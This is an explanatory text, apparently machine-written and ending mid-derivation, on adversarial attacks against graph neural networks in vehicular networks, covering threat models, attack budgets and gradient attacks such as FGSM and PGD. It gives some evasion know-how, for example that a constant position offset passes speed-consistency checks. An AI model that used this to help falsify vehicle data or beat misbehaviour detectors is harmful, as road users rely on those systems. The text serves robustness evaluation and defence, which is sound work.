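# Adversarial perturbation of node features and links in graph neural networks for vehicular networks

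## Vehicular networks as graphs, and how a graph neural network reads them

In a vehicular network, road vehicles exchange data by radio with one another and with fixed roadside units. *Decentralized Trust Management Model to Detect Malicious Nodes* (Moradi and Yazdani, 2026) summarises standards under which each vehicle broadcasts a safety message every 100 milliseconds, giving its position, speed, heading and acceleration to everyone in range. The links are short-lived because each vehicle's neighbours change as traffic moves. Cryptographic credentials verify who sent a message but not whether its content is true, so a vehicle with valid credentials can still send false data.

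A graph neural network is a machine-learning model whose input is a graph, which consists of nodes, the links between them, and one or more numbers, called features, for each node. It computes each node's output from its own features and those of the nodes around it. The survey *Graph Neural Networks for Vehicular Social Networks* (Binshaflout, Hamrouni and Ghazzai, 2025) lists uses in traffic forecasting, trajectory prediction, signal control, driving assistance, routing and radio connection management.

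Because a graph neural network uses data from a vehicle's neighbours, a false number at one vehicle, or a false link, can alter the output for a different vehicle that reported everything correctly. An adversarial perturbation is a small change of this kind, computed to do as much damage as possible. According to Günnemann, in *Graph Neural Networks*, the first study of such perturbations on graph neural networks appeared in 2018, and work since then has consistently shown that standard models with standard training are not robust to them.

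### Three graphs from the same road

The same stretch of road can yield quite different graphs, depending on what the engineers want to predict.

In the most literal construction, every vehicle and roadside unit is a node, and a link joins any two that communicate. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) define this graph in general form in *Exploring Graph Neural Backdoors in Vehicular Networks*, though they also let a link represent a road. A node's features might be a vehicle's speed and location. Links can have features too, such as the distance between two vehicles or the signal strength between a vehicle and a roadside unit. The graph neural network's output may describe a node (the state of a traffic signal), a link (the reliability of a radio connection) or the whole graph (congestion across a city).

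Security researchers use graph models to judge whether vehicles and messages can be trusted. In Moradi and Yazdani's system, roadside units model the network as a graph and predict a trust score for every vehicle. *Misbehavior detection with spatio-temporal graph neural networks* (Yuce, Ertürk and Aydin, 2024) uses graph models for misbehaviour detection, the search for vehicles that hold valid credentials but send false data. In *Detection of C-V2X Spoofing Attacks using Physical Layer Features*, Greco, Sohail and Marchese (2025) simulated a detector that uses patterns of received signal strength to look for spoofed messages.

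Engineers who allocate radio spectrum use a different graph, in which each node is a transmitter–receiver pair and each link is the interference that one pair causes another. One vehicle can therefore belong to several nodes. *Graph Neural Networks for Scalable Radio Resource Management* (Shen, Shi and colleagues, 2020) formally defines this graph for wireless networks in general. Pair k is node k, and a directed link runs from node j to node k only if transmitter j is within a set distance of receiver k, since distant transmitters cause little interference. The node's features are its own channel h_kk (a description of how the signal travels from transmitter k to receiver k), a priority weight w_k and the noise power σ_k². The link's feature is the interfering channel h_jk. The output for each node is a beamformer v_k, the settings that shape and scale the transmission from several antennas.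 In the simpler problem of power control, the output is a transmit power.

The fit between graph and problem is easy to see in the quantity that decides how fast pair k can communicate, its signal-to-interference-plus-noise ratio:

SINR_k = |h_kk · v_k|² / ( Σ_{j≠k} |h_jk · v_j|² + σ_k² )

The numerator and the noise term come from node k's own features, and the sum is over the links that arrive at k. Falsifying h_kk therefore perturbs a node feature, while falsifying h_jk perturbs a link.

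Versions of this graph differ mostly in how many links they include. *State-Augmented Learnable Algorithms for Resource Management in Wireless Networks* (2022) puts a directed link between every two pairs. Its model outputs one number per node, which a sigmoid function maps to the permitted range of transmit power. *AoI-Driven Queue Management and Power Control in V2V Networks* (2026) represents each vehicle-to-vehicle link as a node with five features, and uses the model's summary of the graph to make decisions about power.

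*Graph Neural Networks and Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Resource Allocation* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2024) models traffic at an intersection as a graph. Each of s vehicles transmits to three nearby vehicles, and each transmitter-receiver pair is a node, giving 3s nodes. Two nodes are linked only if they share a vehicle, which by the paper's estimate keeps each node's number of neighbours near 12 however dense the traffic becomes. If all nodes were linked, each would have 3s − 1 neighbours, or 59 for 20 vehicles. Each link has a weight of 1 − d/d_max, where d is the distance between the two transmitters and d_max is the largest such distance, so nearer transmitters count for more. The node features are, for every subchannel, the strengths of the vehicle-to-vehicle channel and the channel to the base station, and the interference in the previous time slot. A reinforcement-learning agent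 uses the graph model's output and local observations to pick a subchannel and one of three power levels.

A graph for traffic forecasting need not contain any vehicles. In the model of Li, Yu and colleagues (2017), *Diffusion Convolutional Recurrent Neural Network*, the nodes are sensors on the road network, the features are readings such as speed and traffic volume, and the output is the speed at every sensor over the next several time steps. The link between sensors i and j has the weight

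W_ij = exp(−dist(i, j)² / σ²)

if the distance is below a threshold, and zero otherwise; here σ is the standard deviation of the distances. Distance means distance along the road. Two sensors on opposite carriageways may stand metres apart and record very different speeds, and a straight-line measure would wrongly tie them together. Li and colleagues tested the model on 207 sensors in Los Angeles County (the METR-LA dataset) and 325 in the San Francisco Bay Area (PEMS-BAY), with readings in five-minute windows.

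The source of a graph's links affects how an attacker can tamper with them. The sensor graph takes its links from a road map, so false speed readings cannot change them. A graph with a distance threshold is more exposed if the distances come from positions that vehicles report, because a false position can then create or delete a link without any change to the model. In the graph of Ji and colleagues, the links depend on which vehicles communicate with each other.

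### One layer, step by step

Two matrices describe the input. The feature matrix X has one row per node and one column per feature. The adjacency matrix A has a row and a column for every node, with A_ij = 1 if nodes i and j share a link and 0 otherwise.

The graph convolutional network of Kipf and Welling (2016), *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, is the simplest model to work through by hand. They designed it to classify documents in citation networks, on graphs whose links have no direction. Each layer turns a matrix of node representations H^(l) into a new one:

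H^(l+1) = σ( Â H^(l) W^(l) ), with H^(0) = X and Â = D̃^(−1/2) (A + I) D̃^(−1/2)

In this formula, σ is an activation function (not the σ of the noise or distance formulas above), W^(l) is a weight matrix that the model learns in training, I is the identity matrix, and D̃ is a diagonal matrix whose diagonal entries are the row sums of A + I.

In a toy graph, a roadside unit R is linked to three vehicles, a, b and c, which are not linked to each other. Each node has one feature, which might represent how plausible its recent messages look. Its value is 0.2 for R, 1 for both a and b, and −2 for c. The model is a detector that scores each node, and a positive score means "normal".

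Adding I to A gives every node a link to itself; without it, a vehicle's own feature would drop out of its own score. Next comes the count of links. Including the self-link, R has four and each vehicle has two, and these counts fill the diagonal of D̃. The multiplication by D̃^(−1/2) on both sides then divides each entry of A + I by the square root of the product of the two nodes' counts. For a and itself that gives 1/√(2·2) = 0.5, and for a and R it gives 1/√(2·4) = 0.354. The whole of Â is:

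| | R | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **R** | 0.25 | 0.354 | 0.354 | 0.354 |
| **a** | 0.354 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| **b** | 0.354 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| **c** | 0.354 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The division keeps a node's sum from growing large merely because the node has many links. Kipf and Welling chose this exact form because, with an earlier version, repeated layers could make the values explode or vanish.

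Multiplying Â by X replaces each node's feature with a weighted sum over itself and its neighbours. This is the message-passing step. For vehicle a it gives

0.5·1 + 0.354·0.2 = 0.571

A real layer would now multiply the result by the learned weights and apply the activation function. In the toy model the weight is 1 and there is no activation, so a's score is 0.571, and the detector classifies it as normal. Vehicle b gets the same score. R gets 0.05 because the features of a, b and c cancel. Vehicle c gets −0.929, so the detector flags it.

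A graph neural network applies the same learned weights at every node. Bahi (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, counts this among the distinguishing properties of graph networks, since it lets one trained model run on graphs of any size. Vehicular networks need this because vehicles constantly arrive and leave. Shen and colleagues add a related property, permutation equivariance, which means that renumbering the nodes reorders the outputs in the same way without changing their values.

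### How far a change travels

Vehicle c has no effect on a's one-layer score because the entry of Â for a and c is zero. Lowering c's feature from −2 to −3 leaves a's score at 0.571 but reduces R's value from 0.05 to −0.304.

A second layer of the same kind computes a's score from the first-layer values of a and R, and R's value already includes c's feature. The change therefore lowers a's two-layer score from 0.5·0.571 + 0.354·0.05 = 0.303 to 0.178. The drop of 0.125 equals 0.354 × 0.354, the product of the weights along the path from c to R to a. An activation function between the layers can reduce this drop. With ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, R's value becomes 0 and a's score falls only to 0.285.

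The same argument applies at each layer. A node's value after layer L depends on the values that it and its neighbours had after layer L − 1, and those depend on nodes one link further out, so L layers carry a change at most L links. This limit is the same if the weighted sum is replaced by the generic aggregation function that Yang and colleagues use, which may be a mean, a maximum or a learned attention weighting.

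A node can reach another and still have little influence on it. If R had links to 49 vehicles instead of three, the weight along the path from c to a would be 1/(2·50) = 0.01, less than a tenth of what it was. This dilution at busy nodes does not guarantee that the signal stays weak, because learned weights can amplify it.

Vehicular models differ in how far a change at one node can spread. One layer in the model of Li and colleagues sums over several steps of a random walk on the road graph, so a single layer can reach several links. The model also passes its internal state from one time step to the next through another such sum, so a false reading can spread further with every time step. On an interference graph where every two nodes are linked, a single layer exposes the whole network to a change at one node. The model of Ji and colleagues limits the spread by drawing five random neighbours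 per node at each of two layers. An output therefore depends on at most 30 other nodes in a given pass, and a false feature at a node outside that sample has no effect on it.

### Adversarial examples on a graph

Training fits a model by lowering its loss, a number that measures how far its outputs are from the correct ones. An attacker who changes the input of a finished model turns this around and holds the model fixed while searching for the input that raises the loss. Let f be the trained model, y the correct output, and Φ the set of all graphs that the attacker may produce from the true one within a budget, such as at most ten altered links. An adversarial example is the perturbed input (X′, A′) that solves

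maximise Loss( f(X′, A′), y ) over all (X′, A′) in Φ

For vehicle a in the toy graph, the correct output is "normal". The loss grows as the vehicle's score drops below 0.571, and the detector's classification changes when the score falls below zero. Authors also use the term for any perturbed input that a search finds, even if it does not maximize the loss.

An adversarial perturbation differs from random noise because it is chosen to do as much harm as possible. Günnemann observes that random perturbations often have little effect, while specific ones can have a dramatic effect. Shen and colleagues describe their radio model as insensitive to corrupted features, by which they mean partial or imperfect channel measurements. That tolerance is useful on a real road, but it doesn't show how the model would handle errors chosen to do harm.

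Much of the theory of adversarial examples was developed for images, where an attacker can change every pixel slightly. A link in a graph is either present or absent, though its weight can vary, and with 207 nodes there are about 5 × 10³⁶ ways to choose ten undirected links to add or remove. An image classifier processes each picture separately, whereas the nodes of a graph share one input, so a change at c that lowers a's score also changes the scores of R and b.

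## What an attacker can change, know and want

The definition of an adversarial example left open the set Φ of graphs that the attacker may produce. Papers define Φ very differently, and a result that looks alarming under one definition may have little relevance to real roads.

A good starting point is the rule that Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, proposed. They separate the nodes whose output the attacker wants to change, the targets, from the nodes that the attacker can manipulate. If S is the set of manipulable nodes, then

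X′_ui ≠ X_ui only if u ∈ S

A′_uv ≠ A_uv only if u ∈ S or v ∈ S

So a feature can change only in the row of a node in S, and a link can change only if at least one of its ends is in S. Zügner and colleagues had in mind examples such as hijacked online accounts, where the attacker can add or drop friendships one at a time. A vehicle does not have this control over its neighbours.

### Five positions on the road

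| Attacker's position | Entries within reach | Entries out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle with valid credentials that misreports its own state | The self-reported columns of its own row of X; its own row and column of A, if links come from reported positions | Columns that others measure, such as received signal strength; other rows of X; links between two other vehicles |
| Compromised road sensor | Its own row of X, at every time step | Other sensors' rows; all of A, if links come from a road map |
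| Someone who alters channel reports on their way to a controller | Channel values in every report they intercept, on nodes and on links | Data that does not travel in the reports; links that a distance rule leaves out; the physical channels |
| Holder of fake vehicle identities | New rows of X; new rows and columns of A | Existing rows of X; links between existing vehicles |
| Source of radio interference | Entries of A that fall from 1 to 0, if a link means successful reception | The content of X; new links |

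*A Survey on Machine Learning-based Misbehavior Detection Systems* (Boualouache and Engel, 2022) calls the misreporting vehicle an internal attacker because it is an authenticated member of the network. The survey also describes GPS spoofing, in which an attacker feeds false satellite signals to other vehicles' receivers. An honest vehicle then signs and broadcasts a wrong position, so the attacker has changed another vehicle's row of X.

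The road sensor has the most limited reach of the five. Yang and colleagues name compromised roadside sensors as one way to feed fictitious traffic to a signal controller. The false readings change only one row of X and affect other outputs only through message passing. However, Bahi points out that some traffic forecasters learn their links from data instead of taking them from a map. False readings in the training data could then alter A as well.

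The attacker on the reporting path can alter far more. *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks based Spatial Resource Management* (Ghasemi, Zeraatkar and colleagues, 2023) simulates a system in which each transmitter–receiver pair measures its radio channels and sends the values to a central processor, which runs the graph neural network. The attacker changes the values in transit, so it can alter both node and link features. Ghasemi and colleagues make the strong assumptions that every pair is within the attacker's range and that the attacker has learned the channel values, either by listening or by briefly impersonating the processor.

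Attackers can create fake vehicles partly because of a privacy measure. Vehicles use several identifiers to avoid being tracked, and Boualouache and Engel explain that an attacker can present these as separate vehicles, known as Sybils, to fake a traffic jam, for example. *Scalable Attack on Graph Data by Injecting Vicious Nodes*, a 2020 paper on graphs in general, notes that an attacker can give new nodes rather arbitrary features but can change existing nodes only slightly without being noticed. In its experiments, attacks that chose both the links and the features of new nodes did significantly better than attacks that chose only the links and sampled the features at random from the original graph. In a vehicular network, an attacker can set a fake vehicle's features through the messages sent in its name.

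Interference can only remove information. Boualouache and Engel describe vehicles that overload the channel by sending their periodic messages more often, and vehicles that stop forwarding what they receive. The effect on the graph depends on how engineers built it. If a link represents successful reception, the link disappears. In a sensor graph, a lost message leaves a gap in X but does not change A. In a graph built from reported positions, a vehicle whose messages never arrive disappears along with all its links.

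### One false position, several links

In a graph that links vehicles whose reported positions are within a threshold distance of each other, the adjacency matrix A is a function of the node features X, so the attacker cannot choose the two separately.

For example, six vehicles are on a straight road along the x-axis, with vehicle m at (0, 0) and a threshold of 300 m. Vehicle m adds a fixed offset of (250, −150) m to its reported position, a displacement of 292 m. The offset comes from *VeReMi* (van der Heijden, Lukaseder and Kargl, 2018), a public dataset of simulated traffic in Luxembourg in which some vehicles send false positions.

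| Vehicle | Position along the road | True distance from m | Distance from m's claimed position | Link to m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | −200 m | 200 m | 474 m | lost |
| v2 | −100 m | 100 m | 381 m | lost |
| v3 | 150 m | 150 m | 180 m | kept |
| v4 | 400 m | 400 m | 212 m | gained |
| v5 | 500 m | 500 m | 292 m | gained |

One false message has changed two numbers in X and four links in A. If link weights depend on distance, the weight of the link to v3 has changed too.

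The effect also spreads to links that don't involve m, because each link's weight in Kipf and Welling's network depends on how many links its two endpoints have. Counting self-links, v2 and v3 each have four at first, so the weight between them is 1/√(4·4) = 0.25. When v2 loses its link to m, the weight rises to 1/√(3·4) = 0.289, even though v2 and v3 are both honest and neither has moved.

The coupling restricts the attacker as well. Vehicles v1 and v5 are 700 m apart, so no claimed position lies within 300 m of both, and m cannot have links to both at once. An algorithm that flips links one by one would allow both links. The coupling also restricts fake identities. *Cluster Attack* (2021) forbids links between fake nodes because connected fakes are easier to find, but a distance rule links two fake vehicles whenever they claim to be near each other.

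How much the lie changes A depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 600 m instead of 300 m, all five vehicles would have links to m before and after the lie, and A would not change. Bahi warns that an arbitrary threshold in a constructed graph "silently determines the result", and this applies equally to results about attacks.

### Aims and timing

Jin, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs*, fit the attacker's aim and timing into a single problem. Rewritten as a maximisation, it is

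maximise Σ_{u∈T} Loss( f_θ(X′, A′)_u, y_u ) over all (X′, A′) in Φ

Here T is the set of target nodes and θ is the model's learned parameters. If the model was trained on the true graph, θ is fixed and the attack is an evasion attack. In a poisoning attack, the model is trained on the perturbed graph, so θ changes with each candidate perturbation, which makes the problem much harder to solve.

Zügner and colleagues considered poisoning the more realistic case for their task, classifying nodes in one large fixed graph, because the model trains on the same graph that it later classifies. In most vehicular networks, a model that has already been trained receives a new graph every time the traffic moves, so evasion is the natural default. Poisoning becomes possible when an operator retrains the model on data collected from the road. Yang and colleagues survey one form of it, backdoors, which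 stay inactive until a trigger appears in the input.

A targeted attack has a small T. The attack is direct if the attacker manipulates the target node itself, as when a vehicle falsifies its own messages to obtain a clean trust score. Zügner and colleagues call it an influencer attack if the attacker changes only other nodes, for instance to get an honest rival flagged. A global attack has every node in T and aims to worsen overall performance, such as a city's average forecasting error or the total data rate of all radio pairs. Boualouache and Engel distinguish rational attackers, who pursue their own interests, from malicious ones, who only want to damage the system. These two types correspond roughly to targeted and global attacks.

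An attacker may also want to leave the classification of other nodes unchanged, so that the attack draws no attention. *Cluster Attack* tries to do this for all nodes within a set number of links of its victims, though message passing makes it difficult.

### Levels of knowledge

The papers do not use the labels white-box, grey-box and black-box on a common scale. *Graph Robustness Benchmark* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2021), a standard set of tests for attacks and defences, uses only two of the labels, and the definitions in the other papers differ from the benchmark's and from each other.

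| | White-box | Grey-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Parameters, training input and labels | Limited knowledge, such as training labels without parameters | Graph and features, plus queries; no parameters or training labels |
| Zheng and colleagues | Everything except randomness at run time | Not used | Graph and training labels, plus a limited number of queries; no model |
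| Yang and colleagues | Parameters, architecture and training process | Part of these, such as the architecture or the training data | Queries and some training samples |
| Ghasemi and colleagues | Exact channels and the model | Limited knowledge, such as the distribution of channels | Nothing |

Jin and colleagues would use "grey-box" for an attacker who has no access to the model but trains a surrogate on the training labels, while Zheng and colleagues would call the same attacker black-box. Yang and colleagues tie the levels to roles. A white-box attacker is typically an insider or an outside contractor who trains the model, a grey-box attacker might take part in federated learning (joint training in which participants send model updates instead of raw data), and a black-box attacker might tamper with data that devices contribute.

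Ghasemi and colleagues use the term "white-box" inconsistently. They define it as knowing both the channels and the model, but then describe their own adversary as white-box with access "only to channel information". Elsewhere they state that the adversary has access to neither the model nor its gradients, which makes the attack black-box under the definitions of Jin and colleagues. Comparing success rates between papers therefore requires ignoring the label and checking separately whether the attacker has the parameters, the graph, the training labels, and the model's outputs for queries.

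Of all the things an attacker might know, the graph is the one authors most often assume without discussion. *A Survey of Adversarial Learning on Graphs* (2020) found that few attack papers limit what the attacker knows about the input data, and that most assume perfect knowledge of it. In *Cluster Attack*, by contrast, the attacker observes only part of the graph and can make only a limited number of queries. In *Bandits for Structure Perturbation-based Black-box Attacks to Graph Neural Networks* (2022), the attacker learns nothing about the model except its confidence scores for the target node.

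For vehicles, partial knowledge is probably the right assumption. Any receiver in range collects its neighbours' positions and speeds from their broadcasts, so the local rows of X are practically public. The rows for the rest of the city are available only to what Boualouache and Engel call a global attacker, which has enough coverage to listen to every vehicle. The attacker may also be able to make few useful queries. A vehicle can observe the transmit power that a controller assigns to it, but a misbehaviour detector may provide no feedback until it excludes the vehicle.

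### Budgets

A budget limits how far (X′, A′) may depart from (X, A). Four kinds cover most of the literature:

- Link flips: Σ_{u<v} |A′_uv − A_uv| ≤ Δ
- Controlled nodes: |S| ≤ k
- Size per feature: |X′_ui − X_ui| ≤ ε_i for every node u in S and every feature i
- Transmit power: P = l_p · Σ_k |h_kk|, with l_p between 0 and 1

The power limit comes from Ghasemi and colleagues, who measure the attacker's power P as a share l_p of the summed strengths of all the pairs' own channels. They also cap the number of channels attacked.

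Papers limit an attacker's changes in different ways. Zügner and colleagues limit the combined number of feature changes and link flips, which works because their features are all 0 or 1. The sum would be meaningless if the features were positions in metres. Zheng and colleagues limit flips to a fixed share of all links. For injected nodes, they limit the number of nodes, the links per node and the range of each feature. *Bandits for Structure Perturbation-based Black-box Attacks to Graph Neural Networks* gives each link a difficulty score, because some links are harder to manipulate than others, and limits both the total score of the flipped links and the number of flips.

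The false position of vehicle m shows how widely these measures can differ. The attacker controls one node, the fewest possible, but flips four of the graph's seven links, or 57%. Jin and colleagues count the changed entries of both matrices, which gives ten, because each flipped link appears twice in A and two coordinates change in X. A budget of 5% of the links would not allow a single flip in this graph, but one vehicle makes four with one message. Weighting each link flip separately in the budget doesn't solve the problem either, because the message makes all four flips together.

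### What counts as small

In image research, a small change is one that a person would not see, and limiting the change to each pixel captures this fairly well. People don't normally inspect the adjacency matrix of a traffic network by eye, and Zügner and colleagues point out that large graphs are unsuitable for visual inspection. They instead require the perturbed graph to keep certain statistics of the original, above all its degree distribution (how many nodes have one link, how many have two, and so on).

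The six-vehicle example meets that requirement. Both before and after the lie, one vehicle has one link, two have two and three have three, although four links have changed.

*Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (2022) argues that numerical limits borrowed from human vision cannot define "unnoticeable" for graphs, because they correlate only weakly with the information a node classifier uses. In its example, an attack on a citation network makes medical papers cite large numbers of linguistics papers. The number of changes may be within budget, but anyone who knows what the nodes represent would find the result absurd.

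On a road, it is physics that makes a report absurd, and software can check for this. Van der Heijden and colleagues tested several such checks. One compares the speed that a vehicle reports with the speed that its successive positions imply:

| ‖p′_t − p′_{t−1}‖ / Δt − s′_t | ≤ τ

where p′ is the reported position, s′ the reported speed, Δt the time between two messages and τ a tolerance, which they varied from 2.5 to 25 m/s. Vehicles in the dataset send one message per second.

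This check ranks attacks quite differently from a norm. A constant offset of 292 m cancels out of the difference p′_t − p′_{t−1}, so a vehicle that applies it from its first message onwards passes at any tolerance. A vehicle that moves a single report forward by only 30 m adds 30 m/s to its implied speed and fails at even the loosest tolerance. The experiments showed the same pattern. The speed check was of little use against the constant offset but worked surprisingly well when a new offset, of up to 300 m in each direction, was drawn for each message. However, honest vehicles that brake for traffic lights can also fail the check.

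A second check rejects a message if the claimed position is farther from the receiver than radio normally carries. With a limit of 300 m, v1 and v2 would reject m's message. With 500 m, none of the five would. Van der Heijden and colleagues found that lower limits catch more attacks but produce more false alarms. Finally, comparing the claimed position with a road map would catch vehicle m if there is no road 150 m to the side of the one it is on. A perturbation of a vehicular graph is therefore small if it passes the checks in use, and its size in metres is a poor guide to whether it will pass.

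### Is the attacker too free?

Zheng and colleagues concede that modifying existing nodes and links is "theoretically possible but practically difficult", because the attacker would need authority over those nodes. They consider injecting nodes more realistic. Bahi similarly objects that many attacks assume a freedom to rewrite arbitrary links that real adversaries may lack, so the practical importance of robustness varies from one field to another.

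Researchers usually defend assuming a well-informed attacker by saying that a designer wants to know the worst case. Jin and colleagues give this reason for assuming white-box access, though they admit such access is rare in practice, and Zügner and colleagues give it for assuming that the attacker knows all the data. *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (2026) instead defines an expected robustness, relates it formally to the conventional adversarial definition, and proposes it as a basis for more realistic evaluation. Expected robustness is informative about typical disturbances but less reassuring against an attacker who looks for exceptions.

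The worst-case reply is sound only if Φ contains everything a real attacker could do. The worst loss over Φ is then at least as large as the worst loss on the road, so a model that withstands every perturbation in Φ will also withstand a real attack. This condition can easily fail for vehicular graphs. A test that lets the attacker flip any links, up to 5% of the total, excludes the single false position of vehicle m, so a model could pass the test and still fail when one vehicle misreports its position. The test can also reject a model because of a combination of links that no set of reported positions could produce.

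The case for granting the attacker full knowledge is much stronger than the case for granting it full freedom of action. Zheng and colleagues appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle, the cryptographic rule that a system should remain secure even if its design becomes public. Insiders or leaks can expose a model, so it is unwise to rely on keeping it secret, and Zügner and colleagues found that their attacks still succeeded when the attacker knew only part of the data. A sensible test for a graph built from reported positions would therefore give the attacker the model and the graph, let it choose any reports that k vehicles could send without failing the plausibility checks, and rebuild the links from those reports each time. Even with full knowledge, vehicle m could not get within 300 m of both v1 and v5.

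## Changing node features

When the links are fixed, as in a sensor graph built from a road map, the attacker can change only the feature matrix X. Speeds and channel strengths vary continuously, so an attacker who has the model can use gradients to choose the changes, much as training uses them to adjust the model's weights.

### One step along the gradient

Training follows the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. The attacker computes the gradient with respect to the features instead. Let G_ui be the rate at which the loss rises as feature i of node u increases. For a small perturbation ΔX,

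Loss(X + ΔX) ≈ Loss(X) + Σ_u Σ_i G_ui · ΔX_ui

If the budget lets each feature i move by at most ε_i, the terms of the sum do not compete with each other, and the attacker can maximise them one at a time. Each term is largest when the change has the same sign as G_ui and the full permitted size:

X′_ui = X_ui + ε_i · sign(G_ui)

This is the fast gradient sign method, which *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) traces to work on images by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy. It uses only the sign of the gradient. A feature with very little influence moves as far as the most influential one, because under this budget changing one feature does not reduce how much the others can change.

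In the toy graph of a roadside unit R and vehicles a, b and c, two layers without an activation give vehicle a the score

0.265·x_R + 0.375·x_a + 0.125·x_b + 0.125·x_c = 0.303

All four weights are positive, so an attacker who wants the detector to flag node a lowers every feature by ε. The score falls by 0.890ε and turns negative once ε exceeds 0.34.

If the budget instead limits the perturbation's Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared changes, the best first-order perturbation is proportional to the gradient itself. The attacker therefore makes the largest changes to the features with the most influence. With a norm of 1, the attacker lowers a's feature by 0.762, R's by 0.539 and those of b and c by 0.254 each, and a's score drops by 0.492.

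### When only some nodes can lie

No single vehicle can rewrite four nodes. The attacker still computes the gradient through the whole graph but applies it only to the rows of X in the manipulable set S, and within those rows only to the columns that the node reports itself. If M_ui is 1 for those entries and 0 for all others, the one-step attack becomes

X′_ui = X_ui + ε_i · M_ui · sign(G_ui)

If the attacker can change only some features, dropping the changes to the others still gives the best first-order attack under a per-feature budget. Under an overall budget, the attacker also scales up the remaining changes to use the full budget.

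The feature change needed to reach the target varies a lot with the compromised node's position. To bring a's score down to zero, a itself has to lower its feature by 0.81. R alone would need a change of 1.14, and b or c alone would need 2.42. An attacker who can choose which k nodes to compromise should, to first order, choose those with the largest Σ_i ε_i |G_ui|, where the sum runs over the features each node reports.

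The method misses link changes when a graph derives its links from reported positions using a hard distance threshold. A tiny shift in position normally leaves every link as it was, so the gradient through A is zero almost everywhere. It therefore doesn't reveal the four links that vehicle m changed with one false position in the earlier example. An attacker or tester has to search for such link changes separately.

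### Repeating the step

The linear approximation holds only near the starting point. With ReLU between the two layers of the toy model, c cannot lower a's score below the 0.285 from the earlier example, and the score reaches that minimum once c has lowered its feature by only 0.14. Extrapolating from the gradient at the starting point would instead put the score at zero after a reduction of 2.42.

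Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking many short steps and computing a new gradient after each one:

X^(t+1) = Π( X^(t) + α · M ⊙ sign(G^(t)) )

Here α is the step length, ⊙ multiplies matrices entry by entry, and Π is the projection, which moves the result to the nearest point within the budget. For a per-feature budget, the projection clips each value to the range X_ui ± ε_i. For an overall budget, it shrinks ΔX to the permitted size, and attackers usually replace the sign with the gradient scaled to a fixed length. The attacker increases the loss, despite the word "descent" in the method's name. Attacks on traffic forecasters run the same loop over readings from several time steps.

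In the ReLU example, the gradient at c vanishes after a short move, so an attacker who controls both c and a would use the rest of an overall budget on a. A vanishing gradient can also stall the search, so PGD is often run from several random starting points.

*A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani, 2026) compares PGD with a single gradient step. The experiments attacked a two-layer graph convolutional network on citation networks, where each node is a scientific paper and its features describe the words in it. PGD took 40 steps with five random restarts, and each step was one-twentieth of the overall budget. With a perturbation of size 10 spread over the whole graph, the single step cut accuracy by 50.0 percentage points on Cora-ML and 47.8 on PubMed, while PGD cut it by 76.2 and 64.1.

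### Features that are only 0 or 1

Some features are binary, such as whether a vehicle reports hard braking. The attacker can only flip these features, and the gradient is a poor guide to which ones to flip. It may point towards increasing a feature that is already 1. Even when a flip is possible, the gradient gives only the slope at the feature's current value, and the slope may change between 0 and 1. For example, ReLU(x − 0.5) has a slope of 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, but changing x from 0 to 1 increases the output by 0.5.

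Wu and colleagues use integrated gradients, an existing method for explaining a model's output, which averages the slope along the whole path. For an input x, a baseline x̄ and a model output F, the score of feature i is

IG_i = (x_i − x̄_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F( x̄ + α(x − x̄) ) / ∂x_i dα

For ReLU(x − 0.5) with x = 1 and baseline 0, this gives 0.5, the correct answer. In practice, a sum over m points replaces the integral. Wu and colleagues use an all-zero matrix as the baseline when they score changes from 1 to 0, and an all-one matrix for changes from 0 to 1. They score features and links this way, then flip the highest-ranked ones until the budget runs out. The score is an estimate, because all the entries change together along the path, while the attacker flips only a few. In an illustration with one target node and 20 points on the path, the scores were close to those obtained by removing each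 node and link in turn.

On 100 random nodes per network, an attack guided by plain gradients left 4% to 6% of nodes correctly classified, and integrated gradients reduced that to between 0% and 1%. The improvement was small because the plain version already succeeded on almost every node. These attacks could also change links, and the link changes accounted for most of their effect. Wu and colleagues report that perturbing features alone generally failed to change the target's class. They explain that a new link affects every feature dimension during message passing, whereas a flipped feature affects only one, and a well-connected target's other neighbours can easily mask that change.

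That finding may not carry over to vehicles. Wu and colleagues' documents had 1,433 or 3,703 binary features, so one flip changed only a tiny part of a node's description. A vehicle or radio pair may have five features, and its speed or channel strength can change greatly. *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* notes that feature attacks can be very effective and that defences against them have received far less attention than defences against changed links.

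Binary features also need their own plausibility rule. Zügner and colleagues let the attacker delete any word from a document but add only words that tend to occur alongside those already there. They build a graph linking words that have appeared together, and allow a new word only if a one-step random walk from the document's existing words reaches it with sufficient probability. For vehicles, a similar rule would reject combinations of flags that never occur in honest traffic.

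### From the input to every output

If the activation functions are removed, the network becomes a product of matrices and the effect of a feature change can be written down exactly. After L layers the output is Â^L X W, where W is the product of all the layers' weight matrices. Subtracting the clean output from the perturbed one leaves

change in output = Â^L · ΔX · W

The left matrix determines which nodes a change reaches and how strongly, and the right matrix determines which features affect which outputs. The clean features X no longer appear, so the same perturbation changes the output by the same amount regardless of the traffic.

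Zügner and colleagues use this linear form as a surrogate for the real model. Suppose that the attacker wants target t moved from its current class c to another class c′. The rate at which feature i of node u shifts the balance between the two classes is

[Â²]_tu · ( W_ic′ − W_ic )

The entries of X act independently, so the attacker can use this formula to rank all possible feature changes and make the best ones the rules allow.

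### The separation principle

Mafi and colleagues ask which perturbation moves the outputs of the whole graph the most. For binary features, the exact problem is to choose at most Γ flips that maximise the movement of a network with ReLU activations, and this is intractable. They relax it twice. They remove the ReLUs, which gives the matrix product above, and they replace the limit on flips with a limit on overall size. Every flip changes an entry by exactly 1, so Γ flips have a squared size of Γ, and every permitted set of flips remains available in the relaxed problem:

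maximise ‖Â^L ΔX W‖₂² subject to ‖ΔX‖_F² ≤ γ

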